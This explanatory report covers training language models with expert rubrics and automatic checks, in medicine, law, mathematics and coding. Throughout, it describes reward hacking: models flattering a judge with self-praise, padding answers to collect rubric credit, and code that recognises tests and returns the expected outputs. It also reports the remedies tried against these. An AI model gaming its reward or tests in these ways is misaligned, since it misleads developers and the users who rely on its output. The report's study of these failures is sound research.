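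Choosing answers by an imperfect score leads to over-optimisation. Suppose the judge's score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. An answer that scores 10 points above average is then only 5 points better on average, and the judge's error accounts for the other 5. As training makes the answers more alike in quality, the error accounts for more of the differences in score. If quality varies only a third as much as the error, the same 10-point lead reflects, on average, 1 point of true quality.

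A judge with a consistent preference is worse than one that errs at random, because the model can learn the preference. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge such preferences in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Training with the ordinary judge raised a small Qwen model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. When the judge also rewarded self-praise in answers, the score fell to 36.1.

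Having physicians write the criteria doesn't prevent the problem. Fan and Yoon trained a model on HealthBench's original rubrics, which physicians wrote, and used a weak judge to apply them. The model's reward rose while its scores from three stronger judges fell, even though the criteria stayed the same throughout.

### What the rubric leaves out

A better judge solved only part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had their three strongest models compare answers from before and after training with GPT-OSS-120B. These models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical questions when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when not given it. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

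The researchers trace this to what the rubrics reward. In a sample of 500, criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that check whether the content is true or penalise unwanted material carried only 8.6%. Rubric writers can easily list the facts a good answer should mention, but they can't list every way an answer might mislead.

Suppose each additional claim in an answer has a 30% chance of meeting a criterion worth one point and a 10% chance of being false. If the rubric has no penalty for false claims, each new claim raises the expected reward by 0.3 points, and the model should keep adding claims until it runs out of space. For a reader who would deduct four points for a false claim, each addition gains 0.3 points but loses 0.4 on average, making the answer worse by 0.1 points.

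Physicians' rubrics have the same weakness, but to a lesser degree. On HealthBench, 22.5% of the weight goes to correctness and things to avoid. Training on physicians' rubrics might therefore cause less padding, but Mahmoud's team didn't run that comparison.

Their evidence that answers got worse also comes from models, which may have their own biases. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a later experiment, shows how much the choice of judge can affect the result. Two judge models compared answers from before and after rubric training without seeing the rubrics. On medical questions, both preferred the answers from before training, one in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%. On science questions, one preferred the earlier answers in 90% of pairs and the other in only 1%. The medical result is credible, but hiding the rubric from a judge does not make it more neutral.

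The same experiment also scored models on HealthBench criteria that several physicians had agreed on, such as stating an emergency referral clearly. The researchers kept these criteria out of training and called the score on them appropriateness. Training a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on machine-written rubrics raised its score on HealthBench's ordinary criteria, which they called coverage, from 26.6 to 32.1, but lowered its appropriateness score from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria that applied.

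### Attempts to fix rubric rewards

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the problem to the weighted sum. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, and recommending a needless, risky test didn't lower it at all. A model can therefore make up for a missed emergency by mentioning enough minor things, much as Answer B did with the knee.

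Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Suppose an emergency referral and a reminder to drink water are worth one point each, and the model gets the referral right 10% of the time. Under a weighted sum, always adding the reminder earns one point. If the two are grouped, the model earns two points for doing both and nothing otherwise, so always adding the reminder earns only 0.2 points on average. Getting the referral right every time then earns another 1.8. ProRubric also gives each group a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit.

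| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped without rewording | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One mark for the whole rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss in appropriateness, so the weighted sum was part of the problem. Most of the loss remained, which fits Mahmoud's explanation that the rubrics leave too much out. ProRubric did no better than asking the judge for a single score on the whole rubric, the method Gunjal's team preferred in 2025, but it did better in science, where rewriting the criteria mattered more.

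The standard protection since InstructGPT has been a penalty for drifting from the original model. Strengthening this penalty restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning much.

The best medical results in the experiment came from plain imitation, in which the researchers fine-tuned the same model on answers published with RubricHub, a public collection of machine-written rubrics. Its appropriateness score rose to 66.3, well above the untrained model's, and its HealthBench score of 35.1 was slightly higher than ProRubric's 34.7. Imitation had been the weakest method for Gunjal's team, so the quality of the answers evidently matters more than whether the model learns from answers or from rewards. However, imitation lowered the score on medical exam questions from 65.2 to 59.5, while ProRubric left it almost unchanged.

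Other remedies aim to stop the judge from giving undeserved credit. In *MetaRubric*, the judge scores each criterion on whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it, and only the lowest of the three scores counts. The method also rewrites vague criteria during training and gives more weight to criteria the model keeps failing. Compared with ordinary GRPO, it raised accuracy on HealthBench's hardest conversations by 2.5 to 3.2 points, for example from 10.6 to 13.0 for one small model. Fan and Yoon trained each version only once, and another GRPO variant scored slightly higher on that small model, at 13.3.

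*Rubric Dropout* randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step so that no single criterion can dominate what the model learns. The paper reports that this worked better than POW3R, a competing method.

Developers can also stop training before it does damage, if they can tell when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a test that needs no additional judge. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, have it write ten answers, and measure how likely the same model would be to write those answers without the rubric. As the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted, the probabilities with and without the rubric get closer. With the weak judge, the probabilities stopped converging within 100 steps of the point where the three strongest judges' scores peaked, while the training reward kept rising almost to the end. The test can show when a model has stopped learning from its rubric,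 but it can't detect a fault that the rubric doesn't cover.

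## Harvey's legal models from 2024 to 2026

Harvey sells AI software to law firms and companies' legal departments. Since 2024 it has added case law to a model's training data, built its product on general models, and trained its own model using lawyers' criteria. Few companies have published results from all three approaches in one field. However, most of the results come from Harvey and its business partners, which have products to sell.

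### Ten billion tokens of case law

Harvey wanted a model that could answer a client's question thoroughly and cite the court decisions behind the answer. According to OpenAI's *Harvey*, the company first tried fine-tuning general models through public services, and then tried retrieval, in which software finds relevant documents and puts them in the prompt. Winston Weinberg, the lawyer who co-founded Harvey, said that retrieval could handle simple questions but that a lawyer researching cases is "finding ammo for your argument", which is much harder.

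Harvey and OpenAI therefore trained a custom version of GPT-4 on court decisions, first from Delaware and then from the whole United States. The added text was equivalent to 10 billion tokens, over 30 times as much as the *Hippocrates* team used in medicine. Lawyers at ten of the largest law firms then compared the custom model's answers side by side with GPT-4's answers to the same questions, and preferred the custom model's 97% of the time.

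The training text alone can't account for that figure. In a 2024 interview with LawSites, Weinberg described a system that combined pretraining and later training on case law with a search engine, several stages of reasoning, and software that checked for invented cases and weakly supported claims. OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-4 could search for cases in the test. If it couldn't, the lawyers were comparing a system that had search with a model that didn't, and search alone might explain why they preferred Harvey's system in many of the comparisons.

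Weinberg said that lawyers usually chose the custom model's answer because it was longer and more complete. This may not be a bias, since a lawyer looking for arguments has good reason to want more cases. Still, a test with answers of similar length would have been more convincing. The companies ran the test themselves and didn't publish the number of questions. They also reported an 83% increase in factual responses without defining it. If they meant the share of answers that were factual, GPT-4's share was at most 54.6%, because an 83% increase from there gives 100%.

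Lawyers influenced the model long before they judged its answers. Gabe Pereyra, Harvey's other founder, said that much of the project consisted of Harvey's lawyers explaining to the researchers how case law research works. Almost half of the company's 120 employees were lawyers in 2024, and most of those lawyers studied how people in their profession carry out particular tasks. Weinberg called the result "process data" and said that it wasn't publicly available.

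Pereyra explains why in Masters of Scale's *How Harvey is reinventing legal work with AI*. Firms file the final documents of many mergers and lawsuits publicly, so general models have already learned from some of them. But the reasons for drafting a document a certain way mostly stay in partners' heads and firms' emails, and much of the content of those emails belongs to clients. Ten times more court decisions would add little of that reasoning. Pereyra's company profits from the idea that legal expertise is hard to copy, but his argument is plausible, and it applies to any profession that publishes its conclusions and keeps its reasoning private.

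### General models overtake the original system

Harvey measures models on BigLaw Bench, a set of legal tasks that it scores against criteria written by experts. One task asks for a list of statements that don't count as hearsay under US evidence law and a list of hearsay statements that a court can admit anyway. Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) reports that many early models confused or even swapped the lists, while most newer ones get them right, especially with web search. Overall scores rose from 60% for the GPT-4o generation to 90% for the GPT-5 generation.

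Harvey (2025) reported in May that seven models, three of them from OpenAI's competitors, outperformed the "originally benchmarked Harvey system" on this test, less than a year after that first benchmark. Harvey had placed all seven models in its product and optimised them for it, so the test didn't compare a legal system with general models as their developers released them. Harvey doesn't say whether the original system was the case-law model, or whether it stopped using that model. It does say that general models had become much better at basic legal reasoning, which freed its own staff to work on carrying out tasks and using a firm's knowledge.

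Lawyers' judgement remained useful for deciding which models and tools to offer. As de la Roche explains in *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2025), Harvey has three to ten lawyers look at each pair of answers, choose one and give a reason. This takes a lot of labour, because comparing five systems produces ten pairs per task, so 100 tasks with five lawyers per pair require 5,000 votes. In one round, lawyers preferred a Harvey assistant built mainly on GPT-5 to Claude 4.5 in 70% of comparisons, and an older one built mainly on GPT-4.1 in 59%. The newer assistant also scored well above GPT-5 alone. De la Roche attributes its depth partly to a richer set of tools, so a company can evidently use expert feedback to improve a product without changing a model's parameters.

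Around the same time, a speaker from Spellbook, a competitor, said in Artificial Lawyer's *Law Punx* (2025) that fine-tuning had become "a fairly useless technique a lot of the time". Eight months later, Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Trains Open Source Models To Encode Law Firm Workflows* (2026) reported that fine-tuning was coming back. Law firms liked the data security of a model they could control, and developers thought extra training would help with agents, which are models that work through long tasks using software tools. Thomson Reuters was also training open models on its huge store of legal information.

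### From a partner's request to a reward

To train and test such agents, Harvey built the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), which has more than 1,200 tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes a task about the fictional purchase of a software company for $458 million. A partner asks for a memo on change-of-control clauses, which can give the other party to a contract new rights when the company is sold. The files contain eight important contracts and other documents that may not matter, such as an annual report. The model has to find the relevant clauses, judge how much each one threatens the deal and recommend what to do.

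The rubric for this memo has 57 criteria, covering nine problems hidden in the files. One of the simpler criteria requires the memo to say that an exclusive licence would stop being exclusive after the sale, and a harder one requires it to calculate the total financial exposure. The model completes the task only if its memo meets every criterion. Grupen and colleagues defend this standard on the grounds that a report which finds eight of ten risks isn't 80% useful, because a missed risk may come to light after the deal has closed.

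Harvey announced Tenet, a model trained on similar tasks, on 20 August 2026, according to 观察者网's *又一家！美国法律AI公司放弃美国模型，转用Kimi K3* (2026). Harvey started with Kimi K3, whose parameters the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released, and trained it on about 1,750 tasks with an average of 50 criteria each. The total of roughly 87,500 criteria is almost twice as many as physicians wrote for HealthBench.

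The model attempts each task eight times. Each time, it receives a request of about 50 words, searches the client's files, reads documents, drafts the work and saves it. A single attempt can take over 1,000 steps. Another model, Kimi 2.6, then marks the saved documents against the rubric. The reward combines the share of criteria met with the number of legal issues solved, and adds a bonus for a perfect result. As in other rubric training, attempts that score above the average of the eight become more likely. A small additional term favours shorter documents.

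Harvey hasn't published the weights. Suppose that criteria and issues count equally, and that the model solves an issue only by meeting all of its criteria. Two imperfect memos on the software company might then score as follows:

| Memo | Criteria met | Issues solved | Reward from criteria alone | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: finds every issue but omits one detail from each of three | 54 of 57 | 6 of 9 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
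| B: misses one issue worth six criteria | 51 of 57 | 8 of 9 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The combined reward ranks B first, although a partner might well prefer A, which mentions every risk. The right order depends on which details are missing and how serious the missed issue is. Someone with legal judgement therefore has to write the criteria and decide how to combine them.

### How much Tenet improved

Most of the scores below come from *Post Training Kimi K3 with Harvey for Long Horizon Legal Work* by Fireworks AI, which helped train Tenet. The last row comes from Harvey.

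| Test | Kimi K3 | Tenet |
|---|---|---|
| LAB, held-out tasks completed | 10.8% | 19.7% |
| LAB Contracts, held-out tasks completed | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| APEX Agents, corporate law | 58.8% | 74.0% |
| Redline Bench, contract negotiation | 49.3% | 55.5% |
| PRBench, hard questions in law and finance, criteria met | 36.0% | 36.8% |

Tenet completed almost twice as many LAB tasks as its base model, Kimi K3. The held-out set has 120 tasks, according to Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), so the scores correspond to about 24 completed tasks for Tenet and 13 for Kimi K3. The difference of 8.9 percentage points is encouraging but could still be partly luck, because its standard error is about 4.6 points if we treat the two results as independent.

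Requiring a perfect result also magnifies small improvements. If every task had 50 criteria and the model met each one independently with the same probability, raising that probability from 95.6% to 96.8% would raise the share of tasks completed from 10.8% to 19.7%. Tenet's near doubling could therefore come from meeting about one percentage point more of the criteria. That might still matter a great deal to a law firm, since it can mean fewer memos to repair.

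Differences in test conditions are a bigger problem. Harvey ran Tenet itself but took Kimi K3's LAB score from Vals AI, whose results it says are closest to its method. Kimi K3 has since scored 12.9% on Vals AI's revised version of the test. Mercor's *Harvey LAB* reports a score of 14.9%, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 for Legal Work* (2026) reports 26.7% on another version. These tests differ in their tools, judges or tasks, so their scores aren't directly comparable. But Kimi K3's scores vary by about 16 points, more than the 9-point improvement Harvey attributes mainly to training.

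Harvey's own figures for APEX Agents help separate the effect of training from that of the software around the model. Kimi K3's published score was 58.8% in the software of Mercor, the company that made the test, but it scored 67.5% in Harvey's software. Tenet scored 74.0%, which is 15.2 points above Kimi K3's published score. The change of software accounts for 8.7 of those points, and the remaining 6.5 are a better estimate of the effect of training. Mercor also helped Harvey produce its expert training data, so Tenet may have had some advantage on Mercor's tasks, even though it had never seen them.

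The gain of two percentage points on LAB Contracts amounts to only one task, because Harvey tested both models on 50 held-out tasks. Harvey says the 0.8-point change on PRBench was not statistically significant. It sees this as good news, because the model became better at long tasks without losing its general legal knowledge. But the training evidently did little to improve its answers to hard professional questions.

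None of these tests shows whether Harvey needed the lawyers. Tenet was trained on a mix of synthetic data, public legal data and data from human experts, and Harvey doesn't report training a separate version on each type. The types also overlap, since experts reviewed and repaired some of the synthetic data. To find out what the lawyers added, Harvey could train a second model on the same 1,750 tasks with unreviewed, machine-written rubrics, then have other lawyers compare the two models' work without knowing which model produced which.

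Some of Harvey's narrower models offer better evidence that more data can replace expert feedback. For a product that extracts information from up to 10,000 documents at a time, Harvey trained another open model, GLM-5.2, on synthetic and public data. The trained model beat the strongest competing models by 3.6 points on answer quality and 12.1 points on citation quality, at about a tenth of the cost. For reviewing companies before a purchase, Harvey trained the same base model on the model's own most thorough attempts. The share of criteria met rose from 46.1% to 60.1%, largely because the model learned to delegate more of the reading to other agents. Harvey mentions no new expert answers for either model. However, much of the work in both cases is finding information in documents, and more thorough searching helps with that even if the model's legal judgement stays the same.

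### What independent tests add

General models soon moved ahead on LAB. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon completed 27.1% of the held-out tasks in Vals AI's revised test, more than twice as many as Kimi K3. Tenet isn't on that leaderboard, so we don't know whether its training would still give it an advantage. Gemini's result shows that a legal specialist's lead over its base model may be smaller than the next improvement in general models.

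The revision also exposed flaws in the experts' criteria. Harvey removed 17 criteria that no answer could have met and replaced a document that didn't match its task. A model fails a task if it misses any one criterion, so those 17 could have made as many as 17 of the 120 tasks impossible to pass. Developers need to check lawyers' rubrics too, especially when they train a model on thousands of them.

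Rubrics can also miss a serious fault even if every criterion is sound. In Harvey's studies, hallucinations, or invented facts, strongly influenced which answers legal professionals preferred. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* therefore gives no credit for a task if the document contains an invention that would mislead a reader on an important point. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria, the most of any top-15 model, but averaged 1.68 such inventions per task and scored 8.9%. GPT-6.2 Astra met 93.8% of the criteria, averaged 0.06 such inventions and scored 15.0%.

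This is a good argument for having experts judge finished work. Lawyers had already written down what each document should contain, but comparing real outputs showed that the lawyers also cared about something the criteria didn't adequately measure. The reward Harvey describes for Tenet has no separate penalty for invented facts either, although individual criteria may catch some of them.

Astra for Law 6.2 has the highest score on this version of the test, 20.8%. OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) describes the original version as GPT-6 Astra combined with settings, tools and context for legal work. The 6.2 version's lead of 5.8 points over GPT-6.2 Astra may therefore come from better access to legal material, as seemed likely with ChatGPT for Clinicians. OpenAI named Harvey as a customer for Astra for Law less than a month after Tenet's launch, so Harvey evidently didn't expect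 its own model to replace general ones completely.

Specialised training has a clearer advantage on narrow tasks. *Lawma*, a 2025 conference paper, tested models on 260 legal text classification tasks. Small models fine-tuned on labelled examples did far better than GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a few dozen to a few hundred examples were usually enough. Newer general models might narrow the gap, but a researcher who needs to sort 100,000 court decisions into fixed categories would probably still benefit from labelling a few hundred and fine-tuning a small model on them.

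The question is unsettled for open-ended legal work. Alexander Kardos-Nyheim, who founded a company to develop a specialised legal model and now works at Thomson Reuters, expects models trained in legal reasoning to outperform general ones in the long term. But in Hogan Lovells' *HL Influencers* he calls this a hypothesis that nobody has definitively proven.

### Paying lawyers to invent cases

Harvey can't train on its customers' confidential files without their permission, and says it used no customer data for Tenet. Instead, according to The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here*, Harvey's staff lawyers and others hired through companies such as Mercor and Snorkel invented disputes and case files, then graded how well models reasoned about them. Both companies are part of a growing market in which AI developers pay experts to produce training material.

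Harvey hasn't said what it paid or how many hours the lawyers worked, so any estimate depends on guesses. If writing and checking one criterion takes five minutes, a rubric of 50 criteria takes a little over four hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is about $417 per task and $730,000 for all 1,750, not including the cost of creating the case files.

Harvey also used about 150 of Nvidia's B300 chips for two months, or roughly 216,000 chip-hours. At an assumed $5 per chip-hour, this would cost about $1.1 million. On these guesses, removing the lawyers would save a large part of the budget, but less than half. The only relevant price that Harvey's founders have given is for a different project. In 2024, Weinberg told LawSites that developing a specialised tax system with the accounting firm PwC could cost more than $5 million, which would cover much more than experts' time.

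The cost per model falls if developers share what experts produce. Harvey has published most of LAB, including tens of thousands of criteria, and Grupen and colleagues encourage others to use them for training. A competitor can now train a legal model on lawyers' judgements without paying for new ones, at least for the kinds of work LAB covers.

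## Mathematics and programming: an automatic check in place of the expert

Harvey needed lawyers' criteria because no program can check whether a legal memo is sound. In mathematics, a program can often compare a model's answer with the known one, and in programming it can test the code by running it. Expert feedback is therefore most likely to be dispensable in these two fields.

### Human labels on 800,000 steps

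In 2023, human judgement still seemed worth paying for, even in mathematics. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI had people mark each step of a model's solutions to competition problems as correct, incorrect or neutral. They collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

The team used them to train a process reward model, which estimates the probability that each step is right. A solution's score is the product of these probabilities. Ten steps at 98% each give a score of 0.82, but if one drops to 30%, the score falls to 0.25.

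For comparison, the researchers trained an outcome reward model, which learned only from whether each final answer was right. A program could check this without human help. Each reward model then picked one solution from 1,860 for each of 500 test problems.

| How the solution was chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Most common final answer | 69.6% |
| Outcome reward model (automatic labels) | 72.4% |
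| Process reward model (human labels on steps) | 78.2% |

The human labels therefore seem to have added 5.8 percentage points over an automatic check. However, the two reward models learned from different sets of solutions, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. Smaller experiments controlled for this difference, using a large reward model in place of human labellers, and labels on steps still worked better.

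An automatic check of the final answer can't locate a mistake, and it approves a right answer reached by bad reasoning. But researchers soon found ways to judge steps without people. *PRO-Step* (2026) cites two methods from 2024, OmegaPRM and Math-Shepherd, that estimate a step's quality from how often the model goes on to reach the right answer, which is all that people have to supply. Suppose a model finishes a half-written solution eight times and gets the right answer in six. If it adds one more step and then fails all eight times, that step is probably wrong.

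*VeriGate* (2026) warns that a reward model trained on such labels is still open to reward hacking. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) avoids the reward model by having the model build its solution from operations with declared input and output types, so a program can check each step. This works only where someone can specify in advance what counts as a valid step.

### How DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from final answers

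The Chinese company DeepSeek went back to checking final results and trained a model on them directly. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. The first, R1-Zero, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model not yet trained to act as an assistant, and received no human demonstrations of reasoning.

DeepSeek's rewards were verifiable, meaning that a fixed rule computed them. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), one rule checked accuracy, by comparing the answer with a known one or running the code, and another checked that the model had put its reasoning between the required markers. DeepSeek used the same group-based algorithm as the rubric experiments. The model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per training step, for 10,400 steps. Nobody had to read these attempts, which totalled about 5.3 million, over six times the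 number of labels in OpenAI's project.

DeepSeek tracked R1-Zero's progress on the 2024 problems from AIME, an American competition for strong school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Its average accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% (71.0% in the first version of the paper). Taking the most common of many answers to each problem raised accuracy to 86.7%. A random guess is right about once in a thousand tries, so guessing can't explain much of this improvement.

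R1-Zero still depended on data. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^16

For p = 1%, this probability is 15%, so the model will occasionally have a success to learn from. For p = 0.01%, it is 0.16%, so nearly every group of attempts will fail and the model will learn nothing from them. Pretraining on a lot of mathematics and code had made correct solutions likely enough that some attempts passed the check. People had also written the problems, the answers and the software tests. DeepSeek could reuse that work millions of times, but a developer in a field without such a collection would have to create one first.

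### Why DeepSeek added examples and preferences

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. Muddled reasoning that reached the right answer received the same reward as clear reasoning that did so. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, R1, in several stages. Training began with a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning and ended with reinforcement learning that took preferences into account.

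The table shows how each stage changed accuracy on AIME and the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares answers to everyday requests with those of a reference model.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| R1 after the readable examples | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| After reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards | 74.0% | 55.8% |
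| After fine-tuning on about 800,000 selected samples | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| After reinforcement learning that included preferences | 79.8% | 87.6% |

The last stage added 25.5 points on everyday requests but only 1.7 on AIME, about half a problem out of 30. The model had already learned most of its mathematics from checked answers, but much less about writing answers people would want to read. Training on readable examples made its mathematics worse until further training on checked answers restored it.

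This result shows only that correctness and readability needed different training signals. It doesn't show that DeepSeek needed experts for the remaining work, because a DeepSeek model supplied the preferences about helpfulness and another language model scored the AlpacaEval answers.

The preferences were also useful for fewer training steps than rules were. DeepSeek used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training against a learned preference model led to reward hacking. R1-Zero had trained on rule-based rewards for 10,400 steps. Rules can be exploited too, for example by a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected outputs, but a correct rule for matching numbers doesn't get worse as the model improves.

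### Proofs that nobody had to grade

Checking a model's output against a known answer works only for problems somebody has already solved. Proof checkers remove this restriction. In Lean, the best known of them, a user writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions and earlier results. Such a program can therefore reliably check a model's proof even when no human expert has solved the problem.

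In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced that its research system had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains the conjecture in terms of how often a computer has to read its input, a string of 0s and 1s. After T reads, a quantum computer's probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial in the bits, of degree at most 2T. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that if such a polynomial varies appreciably, at least one bit must have a substantial influence on it. A bit's influence is the squared change in the polynomial's value when that bit flips, averaged over all inputs.

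PSI illustrates this with the polynomial

f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The influence of x₃ is 0.01, and that of x₁ and x₂ is 0.02 each. The variance of f over random inputs is 0.0725, and x₄ accounts for 0.0625 of it, so reading x₄ alone removes 86% of the uncertainty. An ordinary computer can keep reading the most influential remaining bit until it can predict the quantum computer's answer. Because the conjecture is true, this takes few enough reads that a quantum computer can't be exponentially better at yes-or-no questions about most random strings.

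PSI's system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day. It later improved the result twice, and Lean accepted the final version. The problem's history shows why this check is valuable. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he blogged in 2019 about an attempted solution that turned out to contain an error. This time he believed the proof before he understood it, partly because of the Lean certificate and partly because other experts had gone through it.

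Later that month, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers. The proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean code, according to Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. A person reading one line every ten seconds would need about 24 years of full-time work to finish it. The automatic check therefore did a job that no developer could realistically have paid experts to do for a single answer.

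Neither announcement describes how the underlying model was trained, so both are evidence about checking a model's work, not about training it. But a developer can use the result of the same check as a reward in training, as often as the available computing power allows.

### What Lean can't judge

Lean would accept a proof that 2 + 3 = 3 + 2 as well as a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, so a model rewarded only for accepted proofs could produce many true statements that no mathematician wants. Someone also has to confirm that the formal statement means what the researchers intended, because Lean would accept a correct proof of the wrong statement too. For a single theorem, this usually takes much less work than reading the proof, but it requires someone who knows the subject.

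People had judged the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture important long before PSI's run. According to Aaronson, it was one of the last open problems about quantum computers' reads that everyone seemed to agree was central, and some researchers built their whole programmes around it. The proof also led to a dispute about what it meant, which Lean can't settle. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos told his followers that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. Aaronson replied that the theorem rules out only one kind of speedup, which he and Ambainis had already conjectured didn't exist, and doesn't affect Shor's algorithm for factoring large numbers.

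A supporter of more data could answer that this judgement was already in the text, since papers had called the conjecture important for years. A model can learn from such papers which open problems experts care about, much as it can learn from forum votes. This works well for famous problems but less well for a question that a model has just invented, because no expert has written about it yet.

Experts also kept working on the proof after Lean had accepted it. Four researchers, three of them at Stanford, wrote an exposition for human readers, who want to know which ideas made the proof work and where else they might apply. Aaronson says he is fatigued by the stream of solved problems and wonders when anyone will have time to digest them. As proofs become easier to produce, the main shortage may be of experts to decide which ones deserve attention.

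### Code that passes its tests but gets rejected

Code can also be checked automatically, but a test suite covers much less than Lean does. It runs the program on some inputs and compares the results with what the test writer expected, so it can accept code that fails on untested inputs or reject correct code that works differently from the original.

SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard benchmark, gives models reported problems from open-source projects to fix and runs hidden tests on their changes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked project maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, to review changes that had passed (METR, 2026). They would have rejected roughly half, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. If the same share applied to a model that scored 60%, maintainers would accept its solutions to only about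 30% of the tasks.

METR warns against reading this as a basic limit on what models can do. The agents, which dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and a chance to revise. But a maintainer's comments are expert feedback, so a model that needs them to produce acceptable code still depends on an expert.

In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value, partly because many of the tests it audited had the opposite fault and rejected correct solutions, and partly because models had seen some of the problems in training. A developer who used such tests as rewards would be training a model to avoid correct answers, since an automatic check repeats its author's mistake every time it runs.

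### Forty hours of a maintainer's time per task

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around whether a project's maintainer would merge the code. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue that correctness has become a minimum requirement and that the maintainer's decision should be the test. The grading combines hidden tests with a rubric written by a maintainer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the second version in *FrontierCode 1.1* and says the rubric covers whether the code behaves correctly, avoids breaking other features, builds cleanly and follows the project's conventions.

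The October version puts more weight on unstated requirements. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives the example of a bug that appears in two places when the request mentions only one. Suppose a calendar program crashes on 29 February when a user imports an event, and the export code contains the same mistake. A model that repairs only the import code passes a test of importing, but a maintainer would expect it to look for the mistake elsewhere.

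Some criteria are blocking, and a change that fails any of them scores zero. Otherwise, the score is a weighted sum of the criteria met. The new version also draws on more projects and requires larger changes.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
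| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

In November, Anthropic reported an average score of 49.1% for its new Claude Fable 5.2, the best in its comparison. This doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 49.1% of Fable's changes.

SWE-2, Cognition's own model, fell from third place to fifth among these six when Cognition tightened the criteria. The company had trained it with reinforcement learning from Kimi K3, the model that Harvey also used. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) presents its result on the older version, 1.1, as close to the frontier, but on the newer one it scored barely half as much as Opus 5.5. Its lead over Kimi K3 was 5.8 points on the old version and 6.2 on the new, so the training was evidently useful beyond the criteria of version 1.1, though it didn't close the gap to the best general models.

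This kind of grading takes a lot of work. More than 20 experienced developers each spent over 40 hours per task, about ten times the earlier guess for one of Harvey's rubrics. At that rate, 1,000 training tasks would take 20 years of full-time work.

Maintainers make mistakes too. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project had accepted, often because reviewers found faults in unusual cases. During one automated audit, an agent discovered a security vulnerability in code a project was already using, which Cognition reported to the maintainers after human review. Checking code well therefore probably requires maintainers to say what they want and automated tools to look for faults they missed.

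### Epoch AI grades models on its own work

Much professional work has no test suite. Epoch AI gave models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. The staff graded the results by hand, using the criteria they would apply to a colleague's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

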